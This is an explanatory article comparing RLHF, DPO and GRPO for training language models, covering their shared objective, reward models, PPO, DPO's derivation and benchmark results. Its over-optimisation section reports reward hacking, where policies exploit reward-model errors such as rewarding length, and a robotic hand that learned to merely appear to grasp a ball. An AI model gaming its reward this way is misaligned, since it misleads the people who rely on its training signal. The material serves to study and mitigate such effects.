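# RLHF, DPO and GRPO compared: what each needs, what it costs and where it applies

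## What the three methods share and where they differ

RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), DPO (direct preference optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are methods for training a language model on judgements of answers. Developers use them late in training, once the model can write fluent text and imitate good answers. In its classic form, RLHF trains a separate network to score answers, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. DPO skips the separate network and trains the language model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each, and shifts the model towards those that score above the group's average.

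### Why developers train on judgements

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. This gives it broad knowledge, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. As an example, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

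The usual next step is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers and the model trains to reproduce them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step when building OpenAI's InstructGPT. Imitation works well for format and style, but *Training Approaches*, from NVIDIA's developer documentation, lists three limits. Good demonstrations for every edge case are expensive, a model trained on a small set tends to copy the answers without the process behind them, and it often fails on prompts unlike its examples. Example answers also don't show what is wrong with the answers the model already gives.

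Judgements can supply that information, and they are often easier to collect. Many people who couldn't write a good summary of a technical article can still tell which of two summaries is better. Labelers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Some of that gain came from the imitation step, so the figure overstates the effect of the judgements alone.

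### The objective and its terms

The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It is a probability distribution over answers *y* to a prompt *x*, written π_θ(*y* | *x*), where θ stands for the model's weights. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy from before this stage of training, usually the model produced by the imitation stage. A reward *r*(*x*, *y*) is a single number for how good an answer is. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

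With these terms the objective that the methods share fits on one line:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first part is the expected reward, which is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second is the KL penalty, which is based on the KL divergence: the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of π_θ/π_ref. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more weight on answers that were unlikely under the reference model. Beta sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

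Lowering beta makes the optimal policy favour higher-reward answers more strongly. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and the rewards are 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B. With beta at 1, the policy that maximises the objective gives A 73% of the time. With beta at 0.5 the figure is 88%, and at 0.1 it is above 99.99%.

Rafailov and colleagues gave two reasons for penalizing a policy as it moves away from its starting model. A learned reward is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so a policy that moves too far ends up being optimized for unreliable scores. The penalty also preserves variety, because training on reward alone could lead the model to give a single high-scoring answer to each prompt.

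*DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, uses the same objective without human preferences. A program checks each answer, and the reward is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) writes GRPO's objective with the same KL term. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains that DPO starts from the exact solution of this objective and uses it to train the policy on pairs of responses without fitting a reward model.

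Real training runs depart from the common formula. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under certain conditions. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, KL penalties have become less common in training on checkable answers. Many reasoning projects drop the penalty, which amounts to setting beta to zero.

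The objective takes the reward as given, but a preference pair contains no number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning:

$$P(a\ \text{beats}\ b)=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give each answer an even chance. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The model therefore expects labelers to pick the worse answer some of the time, most often when the two are close. (The 73% and 88% also appeared in the toy case above. DPO's derivation exploits this likeness between the two formulas.)

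The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. A reward fitted to pairs therefore has no fixed zero, and it can rank two answers without showing whether either is good, whereas a program's pass or fail has a fixed meaning. RLHF uses the formula to fit a reward model to the pairs. DPO replaces *r* in the formula with the policy's own probabilities, measured against the reference model's.

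The methods also differ in whether they train online or offline. Online training uses answers sampled from the current policy, so the data change as the model changes. Offline training uses a fixed set collected beforehand. DPO in its original form is offline, and its users often take the pairs from public datasets, where another model may have written the answers. GRPO is online. Classic RLHF trains the policy online but uses a largely fixed set of human comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues collected most of their comparisons on answers from the imitation-trained models, fitted the reward model to those comparisons, and then used it to score the policy's new answers.

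### The three-way scheme and its claims

Guides for practitioners often present the methods as three styles of supervision: RLHF uses a learned model to score answers, DPO compares pairs of answers directly, and GRPO scores answers by fixed rules or by a rubric (a list of written criteria for the prompt). NVIDIA's page gives a similar account. It describes PPO (proximal policy optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm of classic RLHF) as burdened by compute-intensive reward and critic models, DPO as classification on static preference data, and GRPO as scoring groups of outputs against "a deterministic verifier".

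RLHF is flexible, but judging its outputs supposedly takes a lot of resources. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists four models that have to run together: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict rewards. DPO supposedly needs clean preference pairs. The same survey reports that practitioners typically limit it to "high-quality, sanitized datasets", because a wrongly labelled pair affects the policy directly, with no reward model in between to smooth out the error.

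One view is that GRPO works only where a program can check the answer. Lecture slides in Oakland University's *Reward Signals* rate checkable rewards as exact and almost free but narrow, suited to maths, code and formal problems. Their summary of which signal suits which method pairs these rewards with GRPO. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), conversely, describes DPO as a poor fit for rewards computed from metrics and adopts GSPO, a relative of GRPO.

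### Signal source and update rule

The "human feedback" in RLHF is a source of judgements, whereas DPO and GRPO are rules for turning judgements into changes in a model's weights. A developer can therefore use GRPO within RLHF, and Lambert lists it with PPO among the algorithms for that purpose.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GRPO, describes each training method by its data source, its reward function and its algorithm. The algorithm converts the reward into a coefficient that sets how strongly to reinforce or penalise each answer. The paper's table of methods lists a rule as the reward function for DPO and a reward model for PPO and GRPO, the reverse of the popular scheme. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a small preprint, similarly separates inferring reward information from using it to improve the policy.

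The update rules differ in the form of judgement they use. PPO and GRPO need a numerical score for each newly generated answer. Both then compute an advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than expected. In PPO the critic estimates the expected score, while GRPO uses the group's average. The DPO loss needs pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and it raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with both measured against the reference model.

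Developers routinely convert preference pairs into scores and scores into pairs. To turn pairs into scores, they fit a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. To turn scores into pairs, they sample several answers, score them, and keep a high-scoring one and a low-scoring one. This second conversion loses information, because a pair records which answer won but not by how much, and two answers with the same score yield no pair.

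Published work has combined feedback sources and update methods in most of the possible ways. *Tulu 3* (2024) kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, and trained with PPO. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, lists either GRPO or PPO as the update for checkable rewards. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) used one trained reward model that grades by rubric for both offline DPO and online GRPO. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each instruction formed a DPO pair, and the score served as the GRPO reward.

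Rubrics and LLM judges (general language models prompted to grade answers) also work across methods. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) turns a rubric into a score between 0 and 1 through a series of yes-or-no calls to a judge, and uses that score directly as the reward in GRPO. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which introduces Rubric-ARM, the policy produces two answers, a judge uses a generated rubric to pick one, and the policy is trained on that preference with the DPO loss. The system can repeat this for several rounds with new samples, so DPO doesn't have to stay offline either. Rubric-ARM's judge is itself trained, which blurs the line between an LLM judge and a reward model.

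The closest example of using rubrics with PPO is Constitutional AI. The *Technical Survey* describes it as a method in which a feedback model compares pairs of answers against a set of written principles, and PPO optimises the policy on the result. This matches only loosely, because the principles apply to every prompt, while a rubric in the stricter sense applies to a single prompt.

| Source of the signal | PPO | DPO loss | GRPO |
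|---|---|---|---|
| People's pairs | Through a reward model | Rafailov and colleagues | Through a reward model |
| Reward model | Ouyang and colleagues | *RUBRIC-ARROW* | Shao and colleagues |
| Program | *Tulu 3* | Shao and colleagues | Recipe in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* |
| Rubric with LLM judge | Constitutional AI (loose match) | Rubric-ARM | *Many Voices, One Reward* |

A filled cell means that someone has used or described the combination, not necessarily that it works well. Still, swapping one part while keeping the other fixed appears to take little engineering. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) tested two rewards under both PPO and GRPO on a model that handles images and text. One reward measured correctness, and the other also accounted for how verifiable an answer was. Within each update rule, both rewards used the same starting model, data and optimizer settings.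 The changes beyond the reward were modest and included a fixed scaling of GRPO's advantages.

Each popular claim about these methods applies to only one part of a method, either the source of its training signal or its update rule. The compute needed to run a judge depends on the source, so GRPO can require it too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GRPO on roughly 117,000 general user instructions, with rewards from fine-tuned LLM judges. By default, hosting the judges that reason before scoring took four GPU nodes, as many as training the policy. PPO's critic is part of the update rule, so it is needed even without a reward model, as in *Trust, But Verify* (2025), which used PPO with checkable rewards.

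How much wrong labels harm DPO depends on how often they occur and how strongly the loss reacts to them. The error rate depends on who or what labelled the pairs, and a program that compares final answers with a known solution will make different mistakes from a person choosing between two essays. GRPO can be used even on tasks that a program can't check, because its formula takes a number for each answer in the group, and a reward model or a judge with a rubric can provide that number.

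## RLHF: training a judge and optimising against it

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT by running classic RLHF on three sizes of GPT-3 (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). Later experiments on reward models often copy their set-up.

### Comparisons and the reward model

About 40 contract labelers, selected with a screening test, ranked answers to roughly 33,000 prompts. Four in five of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, and labelers wrote the rest. For each prompt, a labeler ranked four to nine answers, which is quicker than judging pairs one at a time. Ranking 4 answers gives 6 preference pairs, and ranking 9 gives 36.

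The reward model starts as a pretrained language model. Developers remove its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities, and replace it with a layer that outputs a single number. Training then applies the Bradley-Terry formula. For a chosen answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*, the loss is

$$-\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% chance that the labeler prefers the chosen answer, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeler had picked the other answer, the loss would have been 1.17. Training pushes the two scores apart in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the wrong outcome, which is 31% here, so pairs it already ranks correctly and confidently barely change its weights.

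Pairs from one ranking overlap, because each answer appears in several of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, which also let them run the network only once per answer. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. They then shifted the scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged zero.

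### Scoring new answers and updating the policy

The reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The policy generated an answer to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and PPO adjusted the policy. The team repeated this for 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt.

With the KL penalty, the reward for a single answer is

$$R=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

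If a 100-token answer scores 1.2 and the policy gives each token a probability 10% higher than the reference model does, the whole answer is about 14,000 times as likely under the policy (1.1 to the power of 100). The natural logarithm of that ratio is 9.5. With beta at 0.02, the value in InstructGPT, the penalty is 0.19 and the reward drops to 1.01. With beta at 0.2, the penalty is 1.91 and the reward drops to -0.71.

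InstructGPT's critic, or value network, was a second 6-billion-parameter network that started as a copy of the reward model. At each token, the critic predicts the reward still to come. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the change in that prediction plus any reward that arrives at that token. If the prediction goes from 0.5 to 0.9 when the policy adds a token, that token's advantage is 0.4, ignoring the KL penalty. If the finished answer then scores 1.2 against a last prediction of 0.9, the final token's advantage is 0.3. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The critic thus spreads the answer's single score over its tokens. Lambert notes that methods without a critic give every token in an answer the same advantage.

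The update itself has a brake. InstructGPT's training collected 512 answers at a time and split them into eight small batches, with one update on each. By the later updates the policy was no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy sampled it, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

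where *A* is the advantage and the clip function holds ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. Ouyang and colleagues set ε to 0.2. For a token with an advantage of 0.4, the objective grows as the token becomes more likely, reaches 0.48 at a ratio of 1.2, and then stays flat. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further. Taking the smaller of the two terms keeps corrections possible: if the same token's ratio has slipped to 0.7, the objective still pulls it back up. The clip compares the policy with its own recent version and so restrains each step, whereas the KL penalty compares it with the reference model and restrains the total distance.

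Training on the reward model's score alone made InstructGPT worse on some public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing pretraining text into the PPO updates greatly reduced these declines, and labelers liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without it.

Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In a fairer comparison, where GPT-3 was given a prompt showing it how to follow instructions, they still preferred the largest InstructGPT 71% of the time. Imitation training produced better answers than prompting, and PPO improved them further. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. Labelers who had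 produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, though Ouyang and colleagues caution that they aligned the model to a specific group of people, mostly their labelers and researchers.

### What a separate reward model makes possible

A reward model's main benefit is that it can score any number of new answers after training on a fixed set of human judgements, which a table of preference pairs can't do. The reward model scored the 256,000 answers that InstructGPT's policies produced in training, so no person had to read them.

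Developers can also reuse a reward model. The InstructGPT team used a single one to train all three sizes of its model. The team also used it to choose among imitation-trained models, because its score predicted human preference better than the usual validation loss, and to judge a contest in which two researchers each spent an hour writing prompts to make plain GPT-3 follow instructions. Other developers use reward models to filter training data or to pick the best of several answers when a user asks a question.

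Developers can also test a reward model before using it to train a policy. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labelers outside the training groups and 72.4% of those made by labelers within them. For comparison, two labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Developers can run similar tests by subject to find, for example, that a reward model is good at spotting unsafe answers but poor at maths.

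Finally, RLHF covers tasks that have no right answer. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. The InstructGPT paper also tested versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks that are mostly easy to score automatically. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time.

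### Over-optimisation

A policy can get a high score by producing good answers or by exploiting a mistake in the reward model, and PPO reinforces both. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what it is meant to measure, or even while making it worse. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses "over-optimisation" only for the measurable form, in which answers get worse according to a better judge than the one used in training.

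Measuring this with people would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" judge, as true quality. The gold judge labelled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the answer it scored higher as chosen. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy using PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They also tried best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged and selects whichever of its *n* answers the proxy scores highest.

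Under both methods the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score's gain with two formulas:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

α reflects how much early optimisation gains, and β how quickly those gains wear off. Both are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-*n* peak at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Past that point, the gold judge rates the trained policy below the one it started from. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula from results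 for *n* up to 1,000, and its predictions held at 60,000.

One riddle from the experiment, about what is full of holes but still holds water, shows the proxy's errors at close range. These are some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked:

| Answers to choose from | Proxy's pick | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
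| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer was among the first ten candidates, but the proxy scored the tornado higher. The gold judge also made a mistake when it rated the pothole above the sponge. The gold score varies erratically like this on a single prompt, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

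Gao and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is random error in the proxy's score. If the score is true quality plus random error, some answers score highly partly because of the error. When quality and error have equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. This noise would slow the improvement but never reverse it. They attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers that drift outside the range the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it when extra length no longer helps.

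Larger proxies withstood optimisation better, with β falling smoothly as their size increased. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies learned almost nothing. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 reached 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reached 0.655. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats the distance the policy may move and the amount of preference data as two separate budgets, which earlier theoretical models often did not do.

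Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula from reinforcement learning to results from the family of methods that includes DPO, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

The main weakness of the original experiment is that its gold judge is a language model similar to the proxies, so it may make some of the same mistakes, which would hide part of the damage. The experiment also doesn't capture the difference between what labelers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Over-optimisation against real people's labels could therefore be worse than these curves show.

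### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is a stronger KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' runs, this had much the same effect as stopping early. The policy settled closer to its starting point, but its gold score at any given distance was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early is still useful, but a developer has to know where the gold score peaks, and the reward model's score doesn't show this because it keeps rising past that point.

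Another approach is to train several reward models and trust an answer less when they disagree about it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-judge experiment with ensembles of five, and in some runs flipped 25% of the labels to simulate human disagreement. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement (the variance of the scores times a constant).

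Suppose five reward models score one answer 2.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and all score a second answer 0.7. The first answer has the higher average, 0.8 to 0.7, only because of the 2.0. Two more cautious rules rank the second answer higher. Taking the lowest score gives the first answer 0.4, and subtracting 0.5 times the variance from the average gives it 0.62, while the second answer scores 0.7 under both rules.

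The cautious rules showed no over-optimisation under best-of-*n* sampling, even with 12,500 answers to choose from, whereas plain averaging did over-optimise when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

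Coste and colleagues made this test easier for ensembles by flipping labels at random, because random errors differ between reward models in a way that shared biases don't. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because sometimes every member made the same kind of mistake. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, as Coste and colleagues' did. Pretraining several models is expensive, but *UMM-RM* (2025) lists cheaper substitutes, such as putting several scoring heads on one shared network or averaging the weights of several reward models into one.

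Refreshed labels address the cause more directly. People compare answers from the current policy, and a new reward model learns from those comparisons before training continues. Gao and colleagues calculated that if *k* rounds each cover an equal share of the distance *d*, and α and β stay the same throughout, the final gold score rises by β*d* log *k*. Under these assumptions, four rounds would let the policy travel four times as far before its peak and gain four times as much. The assumptions therefore have to fail somewhere, as Gao and colleagues expect, but they didn't run the experiment. Choosing which new answers to label is also difficult. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that picking the cases on which an ensemble was most uncertain worked no better than picking at random.

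A larger reward model can also help. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its score largely by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer lengths stayed much more stable. The policy also did better on a benchmark of difficult user requests and was about 3% more accurate on competition maths, though its coding results hardly changed.

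### Accuracy on benchmarks and quality after training

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of cases in which the model scores the better answer higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test of this, built from 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished requests from real users. In most categories the reward model must pick the one good answer from four, so guessing earns 25%. The best model in the paper's results, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on rejecting off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on maths and 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Most of the other leading models scored around 50% or lower on precise instructions. A program can often check answers in both of these weaker areas, so a developer may not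 need a learned judge for them.

Accuracy on the benchmark predicts performance well when the reward model only has to choose among finished answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests, and benchmark scores had a 0.87 correlation with test results.

In PPO training, however, a higher benchmark score did not always mean a better policy. Across 17 runs from the same starting policy, reward models with low scores produced weaker policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about equal quality. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different model lineage than the policy, or because their training prompts differed from those in the PPO run. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good RLHF but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply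 the recipe of a top-ranked reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show mathematically why an accurate reward model can still improve a policy slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the policy's updates depend on how far apart they are. If a reward model ranks every pair correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write, PPO has almost nothing to reinforce. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3. By this bound, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum training time about ten times as long. A less accurate reward model whose scores are more spread out can therefore improve the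 policy faster.

The variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical answers and nearly identical scores to another's. No ranking of reward models can therefore hold for every policy, which is consistent with the PPO results of Malik and colleagues. Some of the proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable value for every possible answer, but experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters gave results consistent with them. Higher variance isn't always better, since a reward model with widely spaced but wrong scores would quickly train the policy towards the wrong behaviour.

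*R-Align* (2026) also found a large gap between benchmark scores and training results. It compared two reward models that produce written judgements, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, with similar scores on three benchmarks. Each then provided the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

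Better benchmarks may close part of this gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, reports a much higher correlation with policy quality than other benchmarks, both for best-of-*n* sampling and for PPO. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting ranking errors by their likely harm, because ordinary accuracy counts them all equally even though some do no harm in training and a few help. Across three model families, the weighted measures usually tracked the trained model's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Benchmarks can rule out poor reward models, but choosing among the good ones still requires trial training runs, with the answers evaluated by people or independent tests.

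## DPO: learning directly from pairs of answers

Classic RLHF first fits a reward model, then trains the policy against it. Rafailov and colleagues merged these two steps. Under the shared objective, every reward has exactly one best policy, so training a policy on pairs of answers can fit a reward at the same time. The DPO loss function follows from this relationship between rewards and policies.

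### From the objective to the loss

For a given reward, the policy that maximises the objective is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. It then divides by *Z*(*x*), the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the toy case with two equally likely answers, rewards of 1 and 0 and a beta of 1, the products are 1.36 and 0.5. Their sum is 1.86, so answer A gets a probability of 1.36/1.86, or 73%.

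Rewriting the objective in terms of π_r shows why no other policy does better:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_r)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is a negative KL divergence, so its maximum is zero, which it reaches only when the policy equals π_r.

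Nobody can compute this policy directly, because *Z* sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 answers that are 100 tokens long. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. In the toy case, the logarithm of π_r/π_ref is 0.38 for answer A and −0.62 for answer B. Both numbers are 0.62 below the true reward, so the difference between them is exactly 1, the same as between the true rewards.

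The last step puts the policy being trained in place of the unknown best policy. For a chosen answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This is the loss that trains a reward model in RLHF, except that beta times the policy's log-ratio (the logarithm of π_θ/π_ref) replaces the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the replacement loses no generality, because every reward function has a matching policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by a constant for each prompt, and that constant can't be inferred from preference pairs.

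A training step takes pairs from the dataset, computes the probability of each answer under the policy and the reference model, and updates the policy. It generates no text. The gradient of the loss for one pair, with *r̂* for the implicit reward, is

$$-\beta\;\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

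Training moves the weights against this gradient, so the term in brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected answer is preferred. It weights each pair in the same way as in reward-model training. This weighting appears to matter, because language models could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues trained them without it.

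*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises an answer's probability when its true chance of being preferred is higher than the chance implied by the policy. If the dataset contains many judgements of the same two answers and 62% of labelers prefer one of them, the updates eventually cancel out when the policy also implies a 62% chance.

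### What the derivation assumes

DPO's derivation uses the Bradley-Terry assumption that a single reward explains the labelers' choices. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can reproduce those preferences, and neither can any DPO policy.

It also assumes that training finds the best policy, which requires a flexible enough model and enough data. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats DPO as a method for predicting preferences and analyzes how closely the policy's log-ratios can match the true odds of one answer beating another. In practice, a dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so many policies can fit it equally well.

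In the original recipe, developers sample both answers in each pair from the reference model. Developers who reuse a public dataset often don't have the model that wrote its answers. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning a model on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the one that wrote the answers.

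Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) dispute the derivation's conclusion in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, arguing that DPO converges to a different policy from the one named in the original paper. Their framework orders training methods by how much information about the reward they need: its value for each answer, the difference between two answers' rewards, or only which answer was preferred. DPO needs only the last, so it is easy to apply but has the least information to learn from.

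### Why chosen answers can become less likely

The loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios, and very different policies can have the same gap. Suppose beta is 0.1. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0, the predicted chance that the labeler prefers the chosen answer is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the log-ratios to +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The predicted chance rises to 62%, and the loss falls to 0.47. The chosen answer is now about seven times as likely as it was at the start, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely.

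Log-ratios of −2 and −7 give the same margin, prediction and loss. But here the chosen answer has dropped to 14% of its original probability and the rejected one to less than 0.1%. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, which don't appear in the loss and which no labeler has compared.

Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It can happen even though the gradient pushes the chosen answer's probability up, because the same weights produce both answers. An update that makes the rejected answer less likely can also make a chosen answer that resembles it less likely.

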